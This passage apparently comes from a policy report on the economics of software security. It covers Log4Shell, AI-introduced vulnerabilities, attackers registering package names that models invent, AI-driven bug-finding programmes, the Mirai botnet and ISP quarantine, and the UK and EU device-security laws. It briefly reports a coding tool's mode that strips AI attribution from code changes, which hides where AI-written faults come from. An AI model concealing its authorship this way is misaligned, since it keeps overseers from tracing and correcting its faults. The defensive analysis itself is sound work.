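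Platforms that check applications also risk losing users, because a builder whose application fails may prefer a host that doesn't run checks. Lovable presented its shorter scan partly as a way to stop delaying builders, which suggests that even a few minutes mattered to the business.

Such moves would reduce the benefit of a strict rule but might not cancel it. Suppose ten of every 100 applications have open databases, and a block would lead eight of the ten builders to fix them. If four of those eight move to a laxer host instead, six databases remain open rather than ten. The rule would do harm overall only if the builders who left ended up with much worse protection than they had before.

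The check is less worthwhile for the platform itself. It loses the subscriptions of the four builders who leave, while most of the benefit from the four repaired databases goes to people who have never paid it anything. A platform acting alone will therefore tend to choose a weaker check than is best for everyone, such as a warning with a "publish anyway" button. A minimum standard for every host would remove the advantage of having weaker checks, though it isn't clear that the EU Cyber Resilience Act covers applications that people only visit in a browser.

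## Faults in open-source components that many programs share

Platforms can change their own defaults, but outsiders write much of the code that their applications run. When a builder asks for a calendar or a chart, the agent usually installs an existing package instead of writing the code itself. That package may need five others, each of which needs a few more, so even a small application can contain hundreds of components that nobody consciously chose. Most are open source, which means anyone may read, copy and change the code, usually for free.

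The people who maintain these components are often volunteers. Hafiz and Ahamed, whose company OpenRefactory looks for faults in open-source projects, describe maintainers who work on their projects outside full-time jobs and can't test on all the systems where their code runs. Suppose 10,000 firms use such a component, and a security review would cost 20,000 and save each firm 100. The review would save the firms a million in total. But the maintainer would bear the cost and get almost none of the benefit, and no firm will spend 20,000 to save 100. If one large firm stood to lose 30,000, it would pay for the review and the other 9,999 would benefit for free. Finding and repairing a fault is close to the best-shot rule, so whether it gets done depends largely on whether any single party has enough at stake.

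### Log4Shell

Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to record events such as failed logins. Volunteers at the non-profit Apache Software Foundation maintain it. From 2013, if the recorded text contained an instruction to look something up, even on another computer, Log4j followed it, whether it came from the program's developers or from a stranger. An attacker only had to get a program to record an instruction pointing to the attacker's own server, for instance by typing it into a username box. The program would then fetch code from that server and run it.

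An engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported the fault privately on 24 November 2021. It became public on 9 December under the name Log4Shell, with a severity of 10 out of 10. A corrected version was available by the next day, but the repair was incomplete, and the maintainers released three more versions that month to deal with related faults.

Getting the repair into other people's programs took far longer. In a study for Google, *Understanding the Impact of Apache Log4j Vulnerability*, Wetter and Ringland (2021) examined the main public collection of Java packages. They first counted more than 35,000 affected packages, then about 17,000 after narrowing the search to the part of Log4j that contained the fault. Most of these packages did not depend on Log4j directly but got it through another component, often five levels down in the chain of dependencies.

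A repair may therefore have to pass through several maintainers before it reaches a program. If there are five in a chain and each has an independent 90% chance of updating within a month, the chance that all five do so is only 59%. This is a weakest-link problem because the slowest maintainer determines how soon the repair arrives. The program's developer can often force the program to use the newer version, but has to know that it contains the old one.

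In its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the US Cyber Safety Review Board reported that one federal department had spent 33,000 hours responding. That is about 16 years of full-time work, and probably much more than the volunteers spent on all four releases. The board called Log4Shell an "endemic vulnerability" and expected unpatched copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

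Two years after the discovery, the security company Veracode scanned about 38,000 applications for its report *State of Log4j Vulnerabilities* (2023). Of these, 2.8% still had a version of Log4j with the Log4Shell fault, and another 32% used an older generation that Apache had stopped supporting in 2015. These older copies mostly escaped Log4Shell, but nobody will repair the next fault found in them. The emergency evidently led most users to install one patch, but not to keep their components up to date.

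### Why money buys repairs more easily than installations

Suppose that in the earlier example each of the 10,000 firms must spend 500 on testing and installing the repair. A donor with 20,000 can pay either for a repair that all the firms can use or for installation at 40 of them. Installation at all 10,000 would cost five million. The donor would also have trouble finding the firms, because there are no sales records for a free component and the firms that most need help may not know they use it.

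The rule that applies to installing fixes depends on who shares the consequences. Within one company it can be the weakest-link rule, as the single forgotten application at Equifax showed. Among unrelated firms it could be the weakest-target rule, but attackers scanned the whole internet for Log4Shell within days, so each firm that installed the fix mainly protected itself and its customers.

A published repair can also make things worse for anyone who doesn't install it, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the fault. According to CyberScoop (2026), the security company VulnCheck found that the average time from a vulnerability's publication to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Faster repair upstream therefore exposes users sooner unless they also install repairs faster.

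Many users appear to be very slow to install repairs. Pixee's *One Fix in a Thousand* (2026) reports figures from the security company Orca, which examined more than 1,200 organisations' live systems for vulnerabilities in packages used to build AI features. Of the 104,390 vulnerabilities that had a repair available, 104,284 (99.9%) were still open. This may overstate the neglect, since a scan of what is installed today can easily miss systems that somebody has already updated. Many of the faults may also be unreachable from outside. But the vulnerabilities in these packages clearly did not persist for lack of repairs.

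### Faults that AI tools introduce

AI tools now write parts of the shared components. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) gives the example of hysteria2, an open-source project in which GitHub Copilot introduced a risk of command injection. A later change, also made with Copilot's help, removed the risk.

Researchers at Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab (SSLab) began counting such cases in May 2025. Their tracker, described in SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar*, starts from public vulnerability advisories. It finds the change that fixed each fault, traces the repaired lines back to the change that introduced them, and searches that earlier change for signs of an AI tool, such as a co-author label or a bot's email address. It then uses a language model to assess whether the earlier change caused the vulnerability.

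The count stood at 74 on 20 March 2026. Four days later, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* listed 78, 43 of them critical or high in severity. The monthly number rose from six in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2026). This rise doesn't show that AI code was becoming less safe, because AI tools were writing more code each month and the tracker can only detect tools that sign their work. Claude Code leads the list partly because it normally leaves a signature, whereas Copilot's inline suggestions leave none.

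The tracker had scanned 46,831 advisories but could trace a repair for only 24% of them, or about 11,240. It found 78 AI-introduced faults among those. If such faults were equally common among the rest, the total would be about 325, before allowing for missing signatures.

Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, estimated 400 to 700 cases across open-source software, five to ten times the number detected. His main example is OpenClaw, a heavily vibe-coded AI agent with more than 300 advisories. The team could confirm only about 20 of them as AI-related because the developers had removed most traces. One project is weak evidence for a multiplier, but the detected count is clearly too low. Zhao told The Register (*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*) that the 74 cases were a lower bound and not a ratio. Tools can also remove the evidence. *VibeGuard* (Xie, 2026) describes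 an "undercover mode" in Claude Code that strips AI attribution from changes.

Zhao also warns, in Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, that models repeat their mistakes across projects. Such a fault is harder to repair than Log4Shell because each copy needs its own patch, whereas Log4j's maintainers could write one patch for everyone.

### Packages that do not exist

An AI tool may also suggest installing a package that does not exist. An attacker who notices the invented name can publish malicious code under it on a public package site, and the next builder who follows the same suggestion will install that code.

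Spracklen and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often this happened by having 16 models produce 576,000 code samples. On average, 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for models with freely available weights. The models invented more than 205,000 different names. When the researchers repeated requests that had produced an invented name, 43% of the names came back in all ten attempts, so an attacker wouldn't have to guess which to register.

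Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and the rates are probably lower for current agents that can search a package site before answering. But in November 2026 Jha and colleagues still listed fake packages among the familiar weaknesses of vibe coding. Sonatype, which sells tools for managing components, reported in its *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* that GPT-5 without live data invented the version number in about 28% of the upgrades it recommended. An invented version is less dangerous than an invented package, because normally only the real maintainers can publish under an existing name.

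Agents that test their own work have some protection, since installing a missing package produces an error. But once somebody registers the name, the installation succeeds and the protection disappears. In 2024 the security researcher Bar Lanyado registered one invented name, "huggingface-cli", with a harmless empty package. People downloaded it more than 30,000 times in three months. The operators of package sites could prevent much of this for everyone by reserving the names that models most often invent, which would take far less effort than teaching every builder to check.

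Real packages carry a related risk. Xie notes that agents often accept any recent version of a package, omit the lockfile that records which versions a program uses, and fail to review installation scripts. On 31 March 2026 attackers published malicious versions of axios, a popular package for sending web requests. A program that always took the newest version could have installed one automatically. A program fixed to an older version would have avoided them, but it would miss the next security patch until somebody updated the setting. Waiting a few days before accepting a release gives others time to notice malicious code, but it also delays fixes for known faults.

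### AI finds faults faster than maintainers repair them

Defenders can use the same models to look for faults. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partner organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within weeks the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions before with an earlier model.

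Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects. One fault it found was in wolfSSL, a component that encrypts connections on billions of devices. The fault would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. The maintainers have patched it, but device makers still have to pass the patch on.

OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits run a similar programme, Patch the Planet. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, engineers review the AI's findings before maintainers see them and then help write the patches. In the table below, the May figures for Anthropic come from a copy of its count that Openwall (2026) posted, and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026). The last column comes from Trail of Bits' public tally.

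| | Anthropic, 22 May 2026 | Anthropic, 2 November 2026 | Patch the Planet, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 281 | 680 | 70 |
| Faults reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 2,036 |
| Faults repaired | 97 | 629 | 466 |
| Share repaired | 6% | 12% | 23% |

Anthropic's share doubled, but the number of unrepaired reports tripled from about 1,500 to 4,460. Maintainers fixed a little over three a day between the two dates. At that rate they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if no new reports arrived.

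The true position is probably less bad than this. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without outside review, and some may be false alarms. It may also miss repairs that maintainers make without announcing them. Maintainers seem to start with the dangerous faults. By May they had repaired 75 of the 530 rated high or critical (14%), but only about 2% of the others. But most of what the models find hasn't reached a maintainer. By November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate findings. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those as real, though this includes faults that were already known.

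Anthropic acknowledges that human review is the bottleneck. Some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly, because they were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-written reports from other people and needed time to design patches. Even a correct report gives a volunteer more work if it comes without a patch.

This may explain some of Patch the Planet's better repair rate. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes giving maintainers patches, along with tests and features they had been meaning to add. The comparison isn't a fair test, however, because projects applied to join Patch the Planet, so their maintainers had presumably set aside time to cooperate. The two programmes may also report different kinds of faults.

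Companies repairing their own code have done better still. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for business customers, those customers used a less capable model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic says this is because open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a private disclosure process that companies don't need for their own software. The customers also suffer the losses if they leave a fault unpatched.

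### What hurried patching costs

Repairs that do get written create work for everyone who uses the software. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 2,500 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities published by notable organisations in July 2026, around five times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Microsoft's security update that month covered 622 vulnerabilities, three times as many as the previous record, set in June.

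A threefold rise in faults need not triple the work of installing updates. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) discusses a forecast that the daily burden on organisations may stay fairly steady, because developers are putting more repairs into each release without releasing more often. A user installs each update once, however many faults it repairs. But an update that changes more code has more ways to break something, so testing it may well take longer.

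Large organisations usually test updates first for this reason, as Schneier on Security notes. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. The update changed how the software detected attacks rather than patching a vulnerability, but an untested patch can fail in the same way.

More outages wouldn't necessarily mean that organisations were patching too fast. Suppose a breach would cost a firm 1 million, and each day without the patch carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of one. Ten days of testing then add 1,000 in expected breach losses. Suppose an untested patch also has a 2% chance of causing an outage that costs 100,000, and testing cuts that chance to 0.5%. Testing saves 1,500 in expected outage losses, so the firm should wait. If the daily chance of a breach doubles, waiting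 costs 2,000 and the firm should install the patch at once, although this makes an outage four times as likely.

The firm's choice may still be wrong for everyone else. An outage at a payment company stops shops from taking money, and a breach exposes customers' records. The firm counts only part of each loss when it decides, and there is no general reason to expect the parts it leaves out to cancel out. Better automatic testing would help in both cases by reducing how long a careful firm has to wait.

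### Ways to pay for maintenance

Most of the money behind Project Glasswing pays for computing. According to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using its model. It gave $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, which support maintainers, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j. The $4 million comes to less than $800 for each of the 5,087 reports Anthropic had sent by November. Credits can pay for writing patches as well as finding faults, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* reports that many partners use the model to write them. But credits can't pay volunteers for the time they spend deciding whether a patch is safe to accept.

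GitHub's *Securing the supply chain at scale* (2025) describes a fund that gave 71 projects training and $10,000 each in grants tied to security work. The projects fixed more than 1,100 problems that GitHub's scanner had flagged, at roughly $650 in grants per problem. Not every flagged problem is exploitable, and without a comparison group it's hard to know how many the maintainers would have fixed anyway.

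Another approach is to pay maintainers a regular income. Tidelift, a company that does this on behalf of business users, found in its 2024 survey that paid maintainers were 55% more likely than unpaid ones to follow important security and maintenance practices. Tidelift has an interest in the result, and businesses may prefer to pay for projects that are already well run. But a regular income pays for reviewing and releasing fixes, which one-off bug hunts leave to somebody else. Paying maintainers and sending engineers with finished patches seem the best ways to address the current shortage of people to check and accept fixes.

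Schneier on Security raises the possibility of a market in which everyone in a network compensates whoever finds a fault and writes the patch. This would spread the cost among the firms that benefit. But an open-source patch is free to all once the maintainers release it, so a firm could leave the network, keep the protection and save the fee. Naghizadeh and Liu identified the same weakness in voluntary security schemes. A large user with enough at stake may still pay, like the firm in the example that would lose 30,000. Components used only by thousands of small firms have no such user, so they are the most likely to need a public grant.

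## The Mirai botnet and the clean-up of insecure devices

A firm that leaves its copy of Log4j unpatched puts its own data at risk, so it has some reason to patch it. People whose devices were hijacked for the Mirai botnet in 2016 had almost no reason to act, because the devices could keep working normally while flooding strangers' websites with traffic. A botnet is a group of hijacked machines that an attacker controls remotely. Mirai consisted largely of home routers, security cameras, printers and digital video recorders.

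### How Mirai spread and whom it hurt

Mirai contacted internet addresses at random. When a device answered, the program tried ten username and password pairs from a list of 62, many of them factory settings that the owner had never changed. If every pair was equally likely to be tried, a device that used one of the listed pairs had a 16% chance of infection each time Mirai contacted it, which happened repeatedly. Each infected device then searched for others and waited for the attacker's commands.

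Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, according to *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* by Antonakakis, April and colleagues. The number of infected devices settled at 200,000 to 300,000 and later peaked at about 600,000. The peak came in late November 2016, and about 100,000 devices were still infected three months later, according to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*.

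One early victim was Krebs on Security, a journalist's website, which received more than 600 gigabits of traffic per second. Others included the hosting company OVH and the Liberian phone company Lonestar Cell. In October 2016 attackers hit Dyn, a company that helps browsers find other companies' websites, cutting many Americans off from sites that nobody had attacked directly. Once Mirai's code became public, rival attackers built dozens of variants. One caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom by attacking home routers. Antonakakis and colleagues counted more than 15,000 attacks by the end of February 2017.

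These floods fit the total-effort rule, with a threshold added. Suppose 200,000 devices produce a flood of 600 gigabits per second, and the target can absorb 400. The target stays online if any third of the devices drop out. The clean-up can therefore succeed without reaching the most careless owner, but each owner who secures a device reduces the flood by only a 200,000th.

### Why neither owners nor makers acted

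In that example, each device sends 3 megabits per second, about as much as a video stream. An owner might never notice, and would gain almost nothing by fixing the device. Many owners couldn't have done much anyway, because the devices often had no good way to install security updates.

The makers could have prevented most of the infections cheaply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unique password adds $1 to the cost of a camera, and that 200,000 cameras without one cause $5 million in damage. Spending $200,000 on passwords would then prevent that damage. But the damage falls on strangers, and a buyer choosing between two cameras that look equally good will take the cheaper one.

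Antonakakis and colleagues found that the market shares and design decisions of a few manufacturers strongly influenced which devices Mirai infected. Those companies were therefore the least-cost avoiders. When the British government consulted device makers, many said they would rather face regulation than compete on security, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *The UK PSTI Act comes into effect*. They seem to have understood that a rule that raises everyone's costs doesn't put careful makers at a disadvantage.

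### Britain's legal minimum

The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 took effect on 29 April 2024. It applies to connected devices that consumers in Britain can buy, from smart speakers to baby monitors. The law bans universal default passwords and easily guessable ones, according to *Regulations*, the guidance from the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), which enforces it. Makers must also publish a way to report security faults and the minimum period for which they will supply security updates, but the law doesn't require that period to be long.

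The password ban targets the method Mirai used. Importers and shops also have duties, which matters because many manufacturers are abroad. DSIT's *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a market study for the British technology department, found that Chinese companies made a quarter of the 1,024 products it listed, and that online marketplaces carried 88% of the brands. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, plus up to £20,000 a day if the breach continues.

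DSIT's researchers also surveyed makers in the months before the law took effect, but only 33 of the 394 they had identified took part. Of those 33, 17 already met the password rule for all their products, 19 had set up a contact for reporting faults, and nine had published how long they would provide updates. At least 85% thought they would probably meet each requirement by the deadline, and most found the rules straightforward, except the one on update periods.

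These results probably overstate the industry's compliance, because some companies refused to take part for fear of revealing that they didn't comply. A separate check of public information on 70 companies found that 46% at least partly met the password rule. For about half, the researchers couldn't find out whether the company had published an update period. Both took place before the deadline, so they are better evidence of how well makers had prepared than of how many now obey the law.

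There is little public sign of enforcement. OPSS listed no formal actions under the product security law from October 2024 to March 2025 or from October 2025 to March 2026. The actions it listed in the first period concerned water balloons, safety glass and the timber in yachts, and those in the second included toys, foaming soap and a network cable. OPSS may have persuaded some companies to comply without formal action, but a maker looking at these lists would have little reason to fear a fine.

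Evidence of the law's effect is weaker still. Hansard's *Draft Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2025) records a parliamentary debate in November 2025 in which the minister said that the law better protects consumers but gave no figures for infections or attacks prevented. In August 2026 the government was still asking businesses for their views as part of an interim review, according to TechWorks' *UK DDCMS* (2026).

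Any effect would be slow to appear, because the law doesn't change devices that people already own. If a camera lasts seven years, only about 37% of those now in use will have been bought since April 2024. Older devices can stay dangerous for a long time. In *Can ISPs help mitigate IoT malware?*, Van Eeten and Hernandez Ganan drew on more than four years of data and still placed Mirai's variants among the dominant families of malware for such devices.

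A national law is also a limited defence against an international botnet. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam accounted for 41.5% of Mirai's early infections. If British homes contained 2% of the devices in a botnet, perfect compliance with British law would reduce a flood of traffic against a British company by only 2%. The law could do much more if makers changed the password on every unit they sell worldwide. Britain has made this a little easier by accepting Japanese and Singaporean security labels, which are based on the same European standard as its own rules. A maker can therefore meet several countries' requirements with one design.

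### Quarantining infected customers

The insecure devices already in people's homes still need to be cleaned up. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) found that 87% of the Mirai-infected addresses they could match to a type of network belonged to consumer broadband providers. A broadband provider can identify and contact the customer using an address, which an outside researcher or a camera maker usually can't.

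The researchers, from Delft University of Technology and two Japanese institutions, worked with a European provider that had several million customers and already quarantined infected connections. A customer in quarantine could reach only 41 approved websites, including webmail, online banking and sources of clean-up tools. Trying to visit any other site led to a page about the infection and how to remove it. Customers could release themselves by filling in a form about the clean-up steps they had taken, ask the staff for help, or wait 30 days.

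Between November 2017 and April 2018, the researchers randomly assigned infected customers to quarantine, an email with the same advice, or a control group that heard nothing for 14 days. They also tracked 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined earlier in 2017 with a more technical message, and customers on two of the provider's other networks, where it sent no warnings about infected devices. They counted a connection as clean after 14 days only if they saw no sign of infection in the following 21 days either.

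| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine, clearer message (trial) | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only (trial) | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No warning (trial) | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Quarantine, older message | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| Cheaper consumer brand, no warning | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| Business network, no warning | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

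Most of the control group's infections also disappeared, so the 92% clean-up rate overstates the effect of quarantine. After 14 days, three of the 40 quarantined customers were still infected, compared with 11 of the 43 who had received no notification. At those rates, the provider would have to quarantine five or six customers to clean up one connection that would otherwise have stayed infected. Because the groups were small, the true difference in infection rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 33 percentage points. Quarantine also worked faster, which matters because an infected device can join an attack at any time.

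Infections often disappeared by themselves because Mirai didn't survive a restart, so switching a printer off for the night removed it. Business customers probably did worse because they leave more of their equipment on all the time. British law does least about this group because it excludes equipment designed for businesses. In April 2026, WiredGov reported that the government had proposed a code of practice for such devices.

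A restart leaves the factory password in place, so one would expect the infection to return. When the researchers infected seven devices in the laboratory, restarted them and put them back online, Mirai reinfected six of them after average times of between two and 47 minutes. Yet only five of the 97 customers from the earlier quarantine showed signs of reinfection in the next five months. Most of the untreated customers whose infections disappeared also stayed clean for at least three weeks. Çetin and colleagues looked for an explanation but didn't find a satisfactory one, and until somebody does, the low reinfection rate isn't good evidence that quarantine has a lasting effect.

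The failure of email is easier to understand. Only eight of the 16 email customers the researchers interviewed remembered receiving the message, whereas all 18 interviewees who had been quarantined with the clearer message remembered theirs.

Many customers cleaned up their connections without understanding the problem. About a third of those in quarantine told the provider they had run a virus scanner on their computer, which does nothing for an infected camera. But about 40% said they had disconnected a device. This works even if the owner misunderstands the cause, but the owner loses the use of the device.

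Few broadband providers have a quarantine system, perhaps because quarantining customers burdens the help desk and risks driving them away. In the provider's records, nearly half of the 137 quarantined customers called the help desk, and six threatened to cancel their contracts. At the trial's rates, quarantining 137 customers would clean up about 25 connections that would otherwise have stayed infected. If all six had left, the provider would have lost one customer for about every four extra clean-ups, while most of the benefit went to strangers. Çetin and colleagues suggest that governments may need to give providers some legal responsibility for infected customers.

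### What hosting companies can influence

A broadband provider controls the connection but not the devices that use it. Companies that host websites can often do more. Noroozian (2020), in *Evaluating Hosting Provider Security Through Abuse Data and the Creation of Metrics*, explains that how much they can do depends on what the customer rents. A customer who rents a whole server controls almost everything on it. In shared hosting, where many customers' websites run on the same server, the company usually manages the server and restricts what each customer can change.

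Researchers can use shared hosting to study how far a company can make up for its customers' carelessness. Tajalizadehkhoob, van Goethem and colleagues (2017), in *Herding Vulnerable Cats*, compared 1,259 shared hosting companies using 15 indicators of security, such as whether websites ran up-to-date software. They grouped the indicators into four factors and found that the companies had a significant influence on two of them, the security of the server software and the security of the web applications running on it. Their influence on web applications is more surprising, because customers often install and manage those themselves.

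After allowing for company size, the four factors together explained between 10% and 19% of the differences between hosting companies in the amount of phishing (fake pages that trick people into giving away passwords) and malicious software. The four factors include precautions that customers control, and the unexplained part includes chance and anything the researchers didn't measure, such as which companies attackers prefer. These percentages therefore don't show how to divide the blame between hosting companies and their customers.

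A factor that explains little of the overall variation can still make a large difference. Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues estimate that a company moving from the worst tenth to the best tenth on web application security would have a quarter as many phishing incidents. The estimate comes from comparing companies, not from an experiment, so part of the difference may arise because companies that keep software up to date also attract more careful customers. Even if the true effect were half as large, few measures aimed at individual website owners would be likely to match it.

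A company that can help may not do so. Canali, Balzarotti and Francillon put their own vulnerable websites on 22 shared hosting providers for 30 days and repeatedly ran five different attacks against each. The vast majority of the providers failed to notice even simple signs of trouble. Their customers, most of whom knew little about security, would have been even less likely to notice.

### How far this applies to AI-built applications

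Like broadband and hosting companies, a few app-building platforms serve a very large number of inexpert owners and can reach owners whom nobody else could identify. The failure of the emails suggests that a dashboard warning with a button to publish anyway will often achieve little. A platform could quarantine a faulty application by restricting access to its builder until somebody repairs it.

The platform has an easier job than the broadband provider in Çetin and colleagues' study. The provider could tell customers only that something in their home was infected, so they had to work out whether it was the camera or the printer. A platform knows which application has the fault, can often identify the database table, and can offer a repair. An installed camera may have no way to receive new software, but an AI agent can rewrite most AI-built applications in minutes, so a quarantine need not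 last long.

Quarantine might also make a bigger difference on these platforms. Restarting an application doesn't add a missing access rule, so these faults won't disappear by themselves as Mirai infections did. If builders would repair 10% of open databases within two weeks when left alone, and 92% after a quarantine, the platform would gain one extra repair for about every 1.2 applications it quarantined, compared with one for every five or six customers quarantined in the trial.

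A late fix, however, helps less with exposed data than with infected devices. Cleaning a device keeps it out of later attacks, but repairing an application does nothing for people whose records a stranger has already copied. The engineer who tested Lovable's showcased sites in 2025 extracted records from several of them in 47 minutes, whereas the median quarantined customer stayed infected for 26 hours. Quarantine is therefore a good response to an application that attackers are using against other people, such as one sending fraudulent email. For exposed personal data, a check before publication is much more useful.

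Taking an application offline can also hurt people who had no part in the mistake. In the quarantine study, 22 of the 137 quarantined customers complained that they couldn't work. If a clinic's booking system is taken offline, the clinic's patients lose access too. A platform should therefore shut off only the exposed records where it can.

Builders can also move an application to their own server, where the platform can no longer inspect or quarantine it. The British law wouldn't set a minimum security standard for it, because the law covers only connected devices and their software. It applies to a security camera's phone app, for example, but not to a booking website.

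## The EU Cyber Resilience Act: minimum requirements before sale

The EU Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), covers more than the British law because it includes software sold without a device. It applies to "products with digital elements", which are hardware and software products that can connect to a device or network, along with any remote data processing that the maker designed and the product needs to work. The Act covers business equipment as well as consumer goods, and it applies to makers anywhere in the world who sell in the EU.

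The Act came into force in December 2024, but most of its duties apply only from 11 December 2027. The duty to report faults began on 11 September 2026. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* confirmed both dates in July 2026. In September, an unofficial guide, cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), still described them as unchanged. Separate Commission rules set out when authorities may delay passing on a fault report, but these don't postpone the makers' reporting deadlines.

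### What a maker has to do

A maker must assess the risks of its product and give it "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks", according to the Act's first annex, as reproduced on cyberresilienceact.eu. Where the risks make it relevant, the product must go on sale with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities. It must also keep out unauthorised users, accept security updates and limit the harm it can do to other people's networks, such as the damage done by cameras infected with Mirai.

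The word "known" leaves out flaws such as a missing access rule in a program that one person built last week, because no public list of vulnerabilities will include them. The requirement to keep out unauthorised users should still cover such flaws. Deng and colleagues found broken access control in 64% of the applications they audited, so many of those applications would probably fail this requirement if the Act applied to them.

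After the sale, the maker must repair vulnerabilities and supply security updates for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. A program for a single conference might need only a few weeks of support. Products on sale before December 2027 are exempt from most of these duties unless the maker later changes them substantially. A security patch usually doesn't count as a substantial change, but a new feature can, and the maker must then assess the product again. This could burden people whose AI agents add several features in an afternoon.

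Fines under the Act can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (penalties article, *The Cyber Resilience Act*, full text copied at cyberresilienceact.eu). Authorities can also order a maker to withdraw a product. A product's class determines who checks it before sale.

| Class | Examples | Who assesses the product |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Games, photo editors, most phone apps | The maker |
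| Important, class I | Password managers, browsers, routers, security cameras | The maker, if it fully applies a harmonised standard; otherwise an outside body |
| Important, class II | Firewalls, systems that detect intruders | An outside body |
| Critical | Smartcards, smart meter gateways | An outside body, or an EU certification scheme if the Commission requires one |

(Makers of open-source products in the two important classes may assess themselves if they publish their technical documentation.)

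A harmonised standard is a detailed technical standard that the EU has recognised as a way to meet the law. As of 27 July 2026, the EU had recognised none for this Act. If it still hasn't recognised any by December 2027, the maker of a password manager will generally need an outside assessor, while the maker of an ordinary phone app will be able to approve its own app without a recognised standard to check it against.

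### Which AI-built software the Act covers

A physiotherapist who has an AI agent write an exercise app and sells it for €3 in an app store counts as a manufacturer under the Act. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission's guidance treats an app that users download and install as a product. Another law firm, CMS, says the manufacturer can be a private individual. The definition includes someone who has a product developed and markets it under their own name, so the physiotherapist has a manufacturer's duty even though she wrote none of the code. The Act also covers the part of the service that stores her customers' records, because the app depends on it, but it doesn't make her responsible for general cloud services that another company designed.

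The Act doesn't cover a free hobby project if its author isn't engaged in a commercial activity. A student who gives away a birdwatching app, with no adverts or paid extras, would probably have no obligations under it. He could come under the Act if he began selling adverts, or if he required users to hand over personal data for reasons other than improving the software's security or compatibility. Accepting donations without intending to make a profit doesn't count as commercial activity, and neither does publishing open-source code that earns its author nothing.

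None of these tests depends on how much harm the software could do. A free app with 100,000 users may hold far more phone numbers than a paid app with 50 users.

The exemption for web-only services matters more for AI-built software. If the physiotherapist offered the same exercises on a website with the same database, the Act would generally not apply, even though a missing database rule would expose the same records to strangers. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the guidance excludes web applications that people use only through a browser, unless they support the functionality of a product. It also excludes progressive web apps, which are websites that people can add to a phone's home screen and use much like an installed app.

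Deng and colleagues classified 8,695 of the 9,041 AI-built applications in their sample as web applications. If people use these only through a browser and none supports another product, the Act could cover at most the other 346, or 3.8%. The real share could be even lower, because the whole sample was open source and many of the developers probably earn nothing from their software. The share may be higher among paid AI-built software, since someone selling a phone app has less reason to publish its code.

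Even so, the exemption would cover most of the exposures described earlier. The databases behind Lovable's showcased sites and Moltbook served web applications, and most of the applications in RedAccess's survey were also web applications. The Act would therefore have done little about these exposures even if it had been fully in force.

Other European laws fill part of the gap. A separate directive sets security duties for cloud services, but generally only for medium-sized and larger providers. Data protection law requires suitable security for web applications of any size that hold personal data, but it doesn't generally require anyone to certify an application before putting it online.

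The boundary also gives builders a reason to avoid the Act by publishing on the web. An AI agent could turn many simple phone apps into progressive web apps in an afternoon. The builder would lose access to some of the phone's features and perhaps some customers, but would no longer have to provide five years of updates. Browsers restrict what a website can do to the phone, so the move may make the phone safer, but it would not make the records in the database any safer.

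### Who answers for a shared component

The Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, would probably count under the Act as an open-source software steward, an organisation that gives lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use. Stewards must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report exploited vulnerabilities in software they help to develop, but authorities can't fine them for breaches. Volunteers who contribute code to somebody else's project have no obligations under the Act, and package sites don't come under it just because they host the code.

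Companies that build the component into products they sell have the heavier duties. They must check it, for example by testing it or reviewing its history of security updates, and deal with its vulnerabilities throughout the product's support period. A company that finds a vulnerability in the component must also tell the maintainer and share any fix it has developed.

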